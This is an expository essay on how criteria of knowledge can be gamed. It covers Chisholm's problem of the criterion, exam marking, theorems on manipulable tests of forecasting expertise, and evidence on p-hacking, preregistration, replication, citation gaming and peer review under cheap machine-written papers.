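To find out how often a criterion misleads her, the editor needs some stories she knows to be true and some she knows to be false. But she seems to need a criterion to pick those out. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of the second or third century CE, used this difficulty against philosophers who claimed to have a criterion of truth. They disagreed about what it was, and could settle the disagreement only with a criterion that everybody already accepted. If they tested the first criterion by a second, they would need a third to test the second.

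The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in a 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*. He distinguished the question of what we know from the question of how to decide whether we know something, and he described three responses:

- **Scepticism:** We can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer them at all.
- **Methodism:** We start with a criterion and use it to find out what we know. An empiricist, for example, might start from the principle that all knowledge of the world comes through the senses.
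- **Particularism:** We start with things we clearly know, such as that we have hands, and work out criteria that fit them.

Chisholm, a particularist, thought methodists choose their starting point arbitrarily. He also thought that if a criterion implied that nobody knows they have hands, we would have a good reason to reject it. He admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic, who wants to know how we can be sure we have hands, but he thought the other two responses beg the question as well.

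Berker singles out Chisholm as the philosopher who came closest to explicitly building his epistemology on luminous conditions. But particularism doesn't need them. A particularist needs some cases that are clear enough to start from, and can leave many others undecided. Williamson's argument leaves plenty of clear cases, so a particularist can accept it.

For an institution, this is also the most practical of the three responses. An editor can begin with stories that later events have proved true or false beyond reasonable doubt, see how her two-source rule would have treated them, and adjust the rule. She may later reject one of her original cases if it conflicts with a rule that has worked well in every other case.

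This has two risks. One is extremal Goodhart again, since a rule that works well for stories that events prove true or false may fail for secret deals that nobody ever confirms. The other is that if some of the stories in her collection are successful forgeries, she will count accepting them in a rule's favour. She can reduce this second risk by starting only with events that many people witnessed, but then her collection will be even less like the stories she finds hardest to judge.

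### Marking exams

Examiners have to decide what a good answer is and also recognise one when they read it. 3:16 AM applies the anti-luminosity argument to a series of essays on *Macbeth* that runs from excellent to poor in steps too small for an examiner to notice. If examiners could always tell when an essay deserved an A, and if knowing this about one essay meant that the next one down deserved an A too, then even the poor essays would deserve one. So some essays must deserve an A although no examiner is in a position to know it.

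The essay considers three repairs: writing more detailed marking schemes, saying only that a candidate's essay is probably an A, and using more markers. It concludes that none of these removes the borderline cases, and that no assessment system can always identify who deserves what. This is right, but it doesn't show how many results are in doubt, which is what most candidates would want to know.

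Suppose that candidates who deserve at least 50 marks should pass, and that the examiner's mark is always within 3 of the mark deserved. Anyone given 53 or more then certainly deserves to pass, and anyone given 46 or less certainly doesn't, so only marks from 47 to 52 are in doubt. If thirty candidates receive each of these marks, 180 results are uncertain. A more detailed marking scheme that reduced the largest error to one mark would leave only the 60 results at 49 and 50 in doubt. More detail can therefore be worth having even though it never removes all doubt.

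The examiners must still decide what to do with the doubtful results. They could pass only candidates with 53 or more, so that everyone who passes deserves to, but then someone who deserves 55 could fail. Or they could send only the doubtful essays to a second marker, because that is where the extra time is most useful.

They could also remove the doubt by defining a pass as an awarded mark of 50 or more. Everybody could then tell who had passed by looking at the list. But "passing" would now describe what the marker wrote rather than what the student had achieved. The Texarkana contract made the same kind of change when it defined success as higher test scores. A student who persuaded a marker to change a 40 to a 50 would meet the new definition.

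So a standard that is hard to monitor need not be easy to game. Uncertainty about an essay mark can help a candidate near the boundary, who deserves 47 marks but may be awarded 50. It can't do much for one who deserves 20, because he will get 23 at most unless he deceives the examiner some other way. Even the candidate near the boundary can't plan on being lucky, because he can't judge the quality of his essay any more exactly than the examiner can.

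A multiple-choice exam has the opposite strengths. A machine can count the correct answers, and hardly anyone will dispute whether a candidate reached the pass mark. But a candidate who has seen a stolen answer key can get every question right without having studied.

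## Whether someone ignorant can always pass a test of knowledge

An examiner could make a stolen answer key useless by asking people about events that haven't happened yet, such as next month's weather, and comparing their answers with what happens. But mathematicians have proved that someone who knows nothing can pass a large class of such tests whatever the weather does. They have also found tests that such a person can't be sure of passing, but each has a drawback.

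The proofs usually concern two people called Bob and Alice. Bob claims to know the probabilities behind a series of events, and Alice wants to find out whether he does. Suppose each day is either wet or dry. Bob's theory gives the probability of rain each day, given any possible record of earlier weather. For example, it might give rain a 30% chance every day, or a 60% chance after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. No single day can refute such a theory, so Alice must decide in advance which weather records will count against which theories.

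A test does not reject the truth if an expert who reports the correct theory is very likely to pass, say with 99% probability, whatever the correct theory is. A test is manipulable if someone who knows nothing about the weather can choose what to say at random and be very likely to pass, whatever the weather turns out to be. The probability in this second definition comes only from that person's random choice.

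### Passing without knowledge

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto 2019) gives a simple example. Alice uses a benchmark that treats each day's weather as a fair coin toss, and she passes Bob if his theory gave the actual weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible weather records, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1 in 1,024. Bob picks one record at random and announces a theory on which that record is impossible and the other 1,023 are equally likely. He fails only if the weather follows the record he ruled out. Since he picked it at random, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, whatever the weather does.

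An honest expert can do much worse. If the chance of rain really is 51% each day and she says so, she beats the benchmark only if it rains on at least six of the ten days, which happens about 40% of the time. This test often rejects a correct forecast, so Alice might hope that a fairer one would also be harder to fool.

The calibration test is fairer, because an expert who reports the correct probabilities will be well calibrated in the long run. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather. If Bob's method is predictable, Nature can make him badly calibrated by making it rain whenever he gives rain less than a 50% chance and keeping it dry otherwise. But if Bob can use chance in choosing his forecasts, he has a method that will almost certainly make him calibrated in the long run, whatever weather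 Nature picks.

Randomness helps because the weather can't depend on a coin that Bob hasn't tossed yet. Suppose he tosses one each morning to decide between saying 49% and 51%. The chance of rain can't depend on which number the coin picks, so if it rains on about half of all days, both forecasts will be nearly right. If it rains more often than that, he can move to a higher pair of numbers. This is a rough picture of such methods, but the theorem holds even if the weather depends on Bob's earlier forecasts.

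Alice can add further checks. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. Someone who says 50% every day will be calibrated over the whole record, and over the odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. He will fail if Alice looks only at the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. However, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a later result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, which shows that Bob can eventually satisfy every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. At some distant date his past forecasts will match the past weather, but his forecast for tomorrow may still be poor.

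### The game against Nature

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem isn't peculiar to calibration. If a test reaches a verdict by a fixed date, uses only Bob's forecasts and the weather, and doesn't reject the truth, then Bob can manipulate it. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a game in which Bob wins if he passes the test and Nature wins if he fails. Nature may pick the weather by any lottery she likes.
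2. Suppose that Nature has to tell Bob which lottery she will use. A lottery over weather records is itself a theory of the weather, so Bob can report it. The test doesn't reject the truth, so he passes with 99% probability.
3. The minimax theorem says that in games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize, a player who has to reveal their lottery first does no worse than one who gets to see the other's.
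4. So Bob has a lottery over theories that gives him a 99% chance of passing even if Nature knows it and picks the worst possible weather. Real weather isn't trying to beat him, so he will do at least as well against that.

The coin-toss exam is a very small case of this. Suppose Bob forecasts the chance of rain for one day, and Alice passes him if the outcome he called more likely happens, counting a forecast of 50% as "dry". An expert who knows the true probability has at least a 50% chance of passing. If Bob always gives the same forecast, one of the two outcomes is certain to fail him. If he tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, he has a 50% chance of passing whatever the weather, the same as the expert's guaranteed minimum. Alice can raise the expert's minimum to 99% by testing over many days, but this also raises the chance Bob can guarantee himself.

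A fixed pass mark on the Brier score doesn't avoid the problem, because if an expert can pass when predicting a fair coin, so can anybody who says 50% every day.

The proof shows that Bob's lottery exists, but it doesn't give him a practical way to find it. In the version of the game that Foster and Vohra use for calibration, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% and plays for ten days has 11¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with more than a thousand digits. Calibration has workable shortcuts, but other tests may not. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate.

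Extra time alone doesn't help Alice much. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the fixed date and found that Bob can still pass unless the test uses forecasts about what would follow weather that hasn't yet occurred. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, let Alice judge the whole infinite record. If she sees only the forecasts Bob makes each day, he can manipulate every test that doesn't reject the truth, except some that are too irregular for anyone to use.

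### Asking for the whole theory in advance

Alice does better if Bob has to hand over his complete theory on the first day, including what he would forecast after weather that never occurs. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a nonmanipulable test of this kind exists, but their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, the global category test, without the continuum hypothesis.

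Alice starts with a numbered list of infinite weather records that includes a continuation of every possible finite beginning. She could use all the records in which rain eventually stops for good, starting with the one in which it never rains. For each record, she calculates a length of time such that, according to Bob's theory, the weather is very unlikely to match the record for that long and then depart from it.

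Suppose Bob's theory is that each day's weather is like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of eleven dry days followed at some point by rain is 1 in 2,048. For the second record Alice waits twelve days, which makes the chance 1 in 4,096, and the chance halves again with each later record. If she rejects Bob whenever the weather follows any listed record for the required time and then departs from it, she will reject a correct theory with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The full test repeats this with smaller and smaller limits on that probability, and rejects Bob only if he would be rejected at every limit. A correct theory then passes with probability one.

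Bob can't protect himself by drawing his theory at random. Each theory he might draw has its own waiting time for the record in which it never rains. Some number of days, perhaps 500, must be longer than the waiting time for 99.9% of them. So if the weather stays dry for 500 days and then turns wet, it meets the condition for rejecting almost every theory he might have drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni show that however Bob randomizes, and whatever the weather has been so far, it can still continue in a way that makes him fail.

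This result is weaker than it may sound. They don't claim that an ignorant Bob is likely to fail, and they don't recommend using the test. Alice also has to get a complete theory out of Bob. Unless he can give her a formula, that means more than a billion forecasts for only thirty days. Most experts can say what they expect tomorrow, but not what they would expect after every sequence of events that might happen before next month.

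Shmaya found another test that Bob can't be sure of passing. Every day, Alice asks him how likely it is that it will rain on infinitely many days, and she passes him if his answers approach the truth. Whatever lottery he uses, some sequences of weather give him at most a 50% chance of passing. Alice can't carry out this test in practice, because nobody will ever find out whether it rained on infinitely many days.

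### How long Bob can put off failure

Even a nonmanipulable test may take longer to expose Bob than Alice can wait. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that for any test that doesn't reject the truth, and any number of days, Bob has a lottery that will very probably keep him from failing within that time. This is because stopping the test after that many days makes it a test with a fixed date, which the game against Nature shows Bob can pass. No single lottery lets him put off failure forever, but he can choose in advance how long he wants to be safe.

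In a limited sense, Bob can protect himself even against unlimited data. If he knows how likely Alice thinks each kind of weather is, he can choose a lottery that she would consider almost certain to pass, however long she waits. Some weather would still expose him, but she thinks it has almost no chance of occurring.

### Limiting the theories Bob may announce

All these results assume that Alice must be ready to accept any theory. If she knows that one of two very different theories is true, she can insist that Bob choose between them. Suppose each theory would pass with 95% probability if it were true, and that data supporting one count against the other. Then an ignorant Bob can't guarantee more than a 52.5% chance of passing.

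A more useful case is weather in which rain has the same chance every day, though Alice doesn't know what it is. She requires Bob to name the chance. As a benchmark, she uses an imaginary forecaster who starts out thinking that every value is equally likely and learns from the weather. After n days, r of them wet, the benchmark's probability of rain tomorrow is

(r + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Alice passes Bob if his theory gave the actual weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. If the true chance of rain is 70%, an expert who forecasts 70% has about a 96% chance of passing after 100 days. If 70 of those days are wet, Bob passes only if his forecast was between roughly 60% and 79%. If 7,000 of 10,000 days are wet, his forecast must be within about one and a half percentage points of 70%.

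This is the same kind of test that an ignorant Bob passed easily in Pomatto's first example. It works here because he can't announce a theory on which one weather record is impossible and all the others are equally likely. Pomatto shows that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing true experts, no other kind of test leaves an ignorant forecaster with a lower guaranteed chance of success.

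He also shows when limiting the theories works. Alice can make Bob's guaranteed chance of passing as small as she likes, given enough data, if and only if she can describe a hypothetical forecaster who is unsure which permitted theory is true and whose resulting forecasts differ as much as possible from each of them. Otherwise Bob can, to some extent, present his ignorance as an expert opinion. For example, if Alice accepts "The chance of rain is fixed, but it is equally likely to be anything" as a theory, Bob can announce it without knowing anything about the weather.

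*A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) examines this case. A theory is exchangeable if the order of wet and dry days makes no difference to a record's probability, and every such theory is equivalent to a fixed but possibly unknown chance of rain. If Alice allows all exchangeable theories, Bob can pass any test that uses a finite amount of data and doesn't reject the truth. With infinite data, she can discover the exact chance of rain and find a test he can't be sure of passing. Oddly, a very accurate estimate of that chance isn't enough for her to do this. The result shows how much Bob's ability to pass depends on whether he may admit to being uncertain.

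Alice excludes some experts when she limits the theories she will test. In an example from *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, she bans theories that too often give forecasts close to 50%. She can then expose an ignorant Bob in a limited time, but she would also turn away someone who correctly told her that the events were like tosses of a fair coin.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) connects these limits with how people learn from evidence. It considers a wide class of opinions, including some that let reasonable people keep disagreeing however much data they share. If Bob may announce any opinion in this class, he can pass every test that doesn't reject honest experts. But if he may announce only opinions that enough shared data would bring into agreement with any compatible opinion, Alice can find a test that he can't manipulate.

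*Claim Validation* (2014) starts from David Hume's doubt that any amount of evidence can establish a general claim, such as that all swans are white. It finds that experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to remain sceptical about such claims, but that a tester can test them if they have to accept that a claim is probably true once there is sufficient evidence for it. A shared standard of sufficient evidence can therefore make it harder for ignorant people to pass as experts, whereas a sceptic about such standards expects them to make it easier.

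### Comparing Bob with somebody else

Alice might test two forecasters against each other. If she knows that at least one of them is informed, a test devised by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein will pick out an informed one with high probability, by selecting the forecaster who gave the actual events the higher probability. It can't expose an ignorant forecaster whose guesses happen to be close to the truth. But according to *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that if both forecasters are ignorant, each can pass a comparative test without coordinating, even if Alice has infinite data.

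Alice can also compare Bob's forecasts with her own. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, supposes that she has an opinion about which theories are likely and updates it as she sees the weather. Bob passes if his forecasts eventually give the actual weather a higher probability than hers do, and if they don't become too similar to hers too quickly. Without the second condition, he could forecast a 60% chance of rain on a day when she forecasts 50% and, if it rained, stay ahead by copying her forecasts forever. With both conditions, she can be certain, given her own opinion, that an ignorant Bob will eventually fail, even if he knows exactly what her opinion is.

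Stewart avoids the earlier theorems by letting true experts fail when Alice is quickly learning the right probabilities herself and so has little need of them. He argues that only someone extremely averse to uncertainty would have reason to insist on a test that passes the true expert under every conceivable theory. A person who hires an expert normally has some idea of what the expert might say, and can accept a small risk of turning a good one away. This is a reasonable compromise, but Alice has to rely on her own opinion, and the test may take forever to reach a verdict.

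### Contracts that ignorant people refuse

Alice may not have to expose Bob if she can persuade him not to apply. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, she pays him a reward for announcing a theory and imposes a larger penalty if her test rejects it. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the penalty is 100, and the test rejects a correct theory 1% of the time. An expert expects to gain 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9, so she accepts. If the test is manipulable with the same 1% risk, an ignorant Bob can guarantee himself the same expected gain, so he accepts too.

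If the test is nonmanipulable, Bob knows that for every lottery he might use, there is weather on which he will almost certainly fail and end up about 90 worse off. If he judges the contract by its worst outcome, he refuses it, and Alice can then tell whether Bob is informed by whether he signs. But if Bob is less cautious, he may decide that such weather is unlikely and sign anyway, and many people who pretend to be experts are presumably not very cautious.

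Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, apply the idea to Karl Popper's view that scientific theories are those that observations could prove false. They find that when experts are strategic, paying them according to whether the data falsify their theories can't separate informed experts from uninformed ones. Contracts based on verification also fail, but some based on a broader notion of refutation succeed.

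Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that needs only one event. Each forecaster receives the other's Brier loss minus his own, plus a small bonus. If the true chance of rain is p, Bob says r and his rival says q, his expected payment is

(q − p)² − (r − p)² + bonus.

An expert who reports p always expects to gain at least the bonus. Suppose Bob knows only that the chance is either 30% or 70%, and fears that his rival knows which. His safest report is 50%, but he then expects to lose 0.04 to an informed rival. If the bonus is 0.02, he expects to lose 0.02 overall, so he refuses.

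The contract relies on Bob's fear of meeting an informed rival. Two ignorant people who agree to give the same forecast will have the same Brier loss, so each collects the bonus whatever happens. An editor who wanted to use this contract would have to make sure her two sources were independent, which is what she has found hardest to check.

### What this means for other kinds of evidence

The sceptic claimed that some ignorant people could meet any usable criterion, perhaps with effort or luck. The theorems prove a stronger result for a much narrower range of criteria. Bob can pass these tests with near certainty, whatever happens, without tampering with the evidence or bribing anyone. The theorems apply only when someone claims to know probabilities and the tester refuses to rule out any theory in advance.

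Most claims to knowledge are more definite than a statement of probabilities. A witness says that the minister was in the room, and a history student says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Suppose Bob had to predict, without a mistake, whether each of the next twenty days would be wet or dry. For any strategy he used, there would be some sequence of wet and dry days that gave him no more than about a one in a million chance of passing. Alice can use this test to find somebody who knows what the weather will be, but not somebody who knows only the probabilities, because that person would nearly always fail too. An ordinary examiner rarely faces this problem, since she can choose questions with definite answers that she already knows.

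The theorems also assume that Bob knows the test. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if he knows the odds with which Alice will choose among possible tests, because he can treat her random choice as a single test. If he doesn't know the odds, he isn't guaranteed to pass, since no single way of choosing a theory at random passes every fair test.

Even when Bob can pass, it may not matter much. Stewart mentions a result by Federico Echenique and Shmaya about someone who uses forecasts to make a long series of decisions. They found a test that true experts pass and that an ignorant person can pass only if following his forecasts does little harm in the long run. That could be enough for a farmer who only wants to know when to harvest, but not for a university deciding whether to give Bob a degree in meteorology, or an editor who wants to call him an expert.

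An ignorant person can't always pass a test of knowledge, but the tests that stop him require some sacrifice. The editor sacrifices very little when she refuses to print "There is a 70% chance that the minister will resign" and insists on being told whether he has signed the letter. Her sources can still lie, but choosing an answer at random won't make a lie match what she finds when she asks to see the letter. A bank that hires someone to estimate the risk of a financial crisis can't insist on a definite answer, because a good forecaster may know only the risk. The bank has to rule out some theories, trust its own prior opinion or find an independent rival forecaster, and each of these requires it to know something about the subject already.

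## What happens when standards of evidence become targets

The theorems about Bob concern what an ignorant person could do, not how often people with something to gain pass real tests without the knowledge being tested. That frequency is hard to measure because successful gaming rarely leaves a trace. Science is probably the best place to look, because researchers publish numerical results, many fields have used the same threshold for decades, and other people can repeat the work.

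### Many tries at one threshold

The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A single planned test of a drug that does nothing will produce a significant result 5% of the time. Significance is an operational criterion, since an editor can check it without knowing whether the drug works.

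A researcher who tries several analyses and reports one that passes is p-hacking. Even with five independent tries, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, so this formula gives only a rough estimate. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations instead. For each scenario, it generated 15,000 datasets with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

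| What the researcher decides after seeing the data | False positives at the 5% threshold | False positives at the 1% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Whether to add 10 people to each group of 20 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
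| All of these | 60.7% | 21.5% |

If a single planned test detects 80% of real effects, real effects pass it 16 times as often as false ones. With all four choices open, that ratio is at most about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.607), even if every real effect passes. Tightening the threshold to 1% helps, but more than a fifth of false claims still pass.

Simmons and his co-authors also ran a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). This first account was entirely true, but it left out the choices that had produced the result.

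Researchers can p-hack without meaning to deceive anyone. Simmons and his co-authors looked at about 30 articles and found that researchers' cut-offs for discarding reaction times as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each cut-off is defensible, so a researcher who picks the one that makes her result significant can easily believe it was the right choice anyway. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

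Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn proposed that authors should fix a stopping rule in advance, list every variable they collected, and normally have at least 20 observations per group. In 2018 they quoted a 2012 article that had cited their paper to justify a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one might have produced a false positive, but this was the opposite of their advice. This may have been a misunderstanding, but it shows that a paper can cite a safeguard without adopting it.

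### Results just past the line

If researchers push results over the significance threshold, published results should bunch just past it. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just below 0.05. The journals' preference for significant results couldn't fully explain this pattern. They estimate that the surplus made up 10% to 20% of the results that only just passed.

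The damage depends on the type of study. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 tests from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 economics journals between 2018 and 2021. About half the results were not significant, and there was only a small excess of results just past the threshold. They estimate that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. An earlier estimate for studies that use instrumental variables, a way of inferring causes without an experiment, was 4.72. A likely reason is that researchers analysing existing data have more choices to make than those who have run a trial.

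The pattern for trials was also very similar to the one in articles from 2005 to 2011. Economists wanted significant results throughout that time, but the standard had not visibly worsened.

These methods detect only results that end up close to the threshold, a large limitation that Brodeur and his co-authors acknowledge. A researcher who keeps trying until her p-value is 0.001, or who invents her data, leaves no bump near the threshold. The methods also can't cleanly separate p-hacking by researchers from selection by journals. So they measure one way that evidence gets worse under the incentives of economics journals, and they count successful forgeries as ordinary results.

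### How bad methods can spread without cheating

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Statisticians have complained about low power in psychology since 1962. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) gathered 44 reviews of statistical power from 1960 to 2011 and found that average power to detect small effects was 24%, with no sign of improvement.

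Their explanation is that careless methods help researchers publish, so successful laboratories pass them on to their students. To show that this could happen even if everyone is honest, they built a model with 100 laboratories. Each has a power W, and puts an amount of effort e, between 1 and 100, into avoiding mistakes. Its false-positive rate is

W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e).

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so their false-positive rate is 5%. One in ten new hypotheses is true, so 12.5% of their studies give a positive result. Effort takes time, so a laboratory this careful has a 63% chance of starting a study in each round, while one that makes the minimum effort starts a study every round. The minimum-effort laboratory has a false-positive rate of 67%, and 68% of its studies give a positive result.

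Journals in the model publish every positive new result and no negative ones, so the careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. About 36% of the careful laboratory's findings are false, compared with 88% of the careless one's. Whenever a laboratory closes, the most successful of ten chosen at random founds a new one with similar methods. If statistical power stays fixed and effort can change, effort declines over generations and false findings increase.

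In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in laboratories' effort but did not stop it. Effort fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the payoff from the original finding. This happened because some careless laboratories always escaped the penalty, and these did best.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a programming error. The original program left out changes in how often each laboratory replicated other people's work. In the corrected version, laboratories at first switch almost entirely to replication, which journals always publish, but they do it with less and less effort. Eventually careless new research becomes more advantageous and takes over again. In a correction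 to their original paper, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error, which doesn't affect their main conclusion.

The model shows that standards can collapse without cheating, but it doesn't show that they have. Its laboratories are rewarded only for publications and replications, and have no other reason to be careful. In Braganza's simulations, people also care about doing the job well and the corruption levels off, which fits the stable record of economics trials better. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* that changes to how science is published and funded can hold back the spread of bad methods in a similar model.

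### Deciding before the results are known

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes her plan before she sees the data. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result, so she no longer needs a significant one. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer it.

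Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The 96% figure is implausible whatever explains the 44%. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the usual target of 80% power would fail to support a fifth of them, as Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uptake of Preregistration*.

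Other researchers have made similar comparisons. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, matched ten Registered Reports in sport and exercise science with 59 ordinary articles. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, looked at experiments on psychic abilities and compared 100 hypotheses from a specialised public registry with 204 from unregistered studies. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered.

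| Field | Type of commitment | Supported with it | Supported without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | Registered Report | 44% | 96% |
| Sport and exercise science | Registered Report | 54% | 79% |
| Parapsychology | Registration with review of the plan | 16% | 47% |
| Sports science | Any preregistration | 46% | 57% |

Tsai and colleagues' figures for Registered Reports in sport and exercise science include every hypothesis. Counting only the first hypothesis in each article, as Scheel and colleagues did, gives support rates of 70% for Registered Reports and 86% for other articles. The difference isn't significant, but with only ten Registered Reports, the comparison can't settle much.

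Parapsychology is an unusually good test because most scientists think there is nothing for it to find. If they are right, about 5% of its hypotheses should pass by luck, so a rate of 47% suggests that passing had become very weak evidence. The rate for preregistered studies was much lower, at 16%, but still above the expected 5%. Wiseman and Watt note that preregistration does nothing to prevent problems such as participants picking up ordinary clues to the right answer, and that researchers never reported results for some of the registered studies.

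The administrators of their registry review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Nobody can alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Ordinary registries demand much less. Wiseman and Watt cite a comparison of psychology studies in which about 68% of results were positive, both in studies preregistered only through an ordinary registry and in studies that weren't preregistered. Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis had registered either a different hypothesis or none.

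The economics trials show the same weakness. Of the 314 articles, 83 were preregistered, but only 44 of those included a detailed analysis plan. Registration alone made almost no difference: a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one among the registered trials, and 1.67 times among the others. The figure was 1.38 for registered trials with a detailed plan and 2.09 for those without one. Results near the 5% threshold were also about 10 percentage points less likely to fall on the significant side when there was a plan.

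But Brodeur and colleagues found no such advantage near the threshold when they compared the trials with detailed plans to unregistered ones. The registered trials without a plan may have been unusually bad, which would weaken the evidence for detailed plans. This part of their study was also exploratory, since they hadn't included it in their own plan.

In nearly all this research, the authors chose whether to preregister. They may prefer a Registered Report for a hypothesis they doubt, since the journal will publish it whatever the result. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which reviewers rated Registered Reports above comparable articles on 19 criteria. This makes it less likely that the format merely attracts weak studies, but that study was observational too. Of the 105 studies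 of such reforms in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025), only five were randomised experiments.

Volunteers may also behave differently from people who have no choice. Brodeur and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that detailed plans might stop being a sign of credible work if journals demanded them from everyone. The evidence from medicine, where registration is often compulsory, is mixed. Wiseman and Watt cite a study in which the reported benefits of treatments for cardiovascular disease shrank once researchers had to register their trials. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study that found no change in the p-values near the threshold after medical journals began requiring registration.

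Judging by the comparisons, committing to a plan seems to help when somebody reviews it and readers can hold the researcher to it. A registration number alone is easy to get and proves very little.

### How many published findings hold up

Repeating studies is a more direct way to check how reliable significant results have been. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers that 54 journals published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies were typically almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55%.

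If none of the original effects had been real, only about 2.5% of the replications would have succeeded, since half of all false positives point the wrong way. If real effects always replicated, a success rate of 55% would mean about 54% of the claims were true. The proportion could be higher, because original studies often exaggerate the size of a real effect, which makes it harder to find again.

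The same study's success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures of success. The study also tried to replicate only positive results, so some decline was to be expected even without p-hacking. Still, statistical significance carried a good deal of information in journals where researchers badly wanted to achieve it, though it wasn't enough by itself for a reader to know that any one of these claims was true.

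### Citations

Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and how often those papers are cited. A common measure is the h-index, which is 10 for someone with ten papers cited at least ten times each. Smaldino and McElreath describe a test of whether it could be gamed. A group of researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and put them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indices rose dramatically.

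*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) offers a tool that separates citations by an author's collaborators and colleagues from those by outsiders. If a researcher has 100 citations and 40 come from people in her network, the strict score counts only the other 60, while an alternative score gives partial credit for the 40. A citation from a colleague can be honest, and Alam says nobody should use either score for hiring, promotion or funding.

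Such a tool would make it harder for a group of friends to inflate one another's scores. But it would count a citation bought from a stranger as independent, just as an editor may accept two sources who have no visible connection. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, are hard to measure for a similar reason, since a count of retracted fakes leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which keep adding to other people's citations.

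### Peer review and machine-written papers

Most journals ask other researchers to judge a paper before they publish it. Language models have made plausible papers much cheaper to write, but reviewers have no more time than before. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when reviewers can properly check only a fraction q of submissions and must otherwise rely on signs such as polish or a good benchmark score. They find that the correlation between a paper's score and its real value is

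1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where r compares the variance of the reviewers' errors, when they rely on such signs, with the variance in the papers' real value. If r is 1 and reviewers can check half the papers, the correlation is 0.89. If submissions then increase fivefold, they can check only a tenth and it falls to 0.74.

This formula applies when every score blends a proper check with a superficial judgement. If each paper instead gets one or the other, as You and colleagues describe, the term (1 − q) shouldn't be squared. The two correlations are then about 0.82 and 0.73, so the scores are less reliable to begin with.

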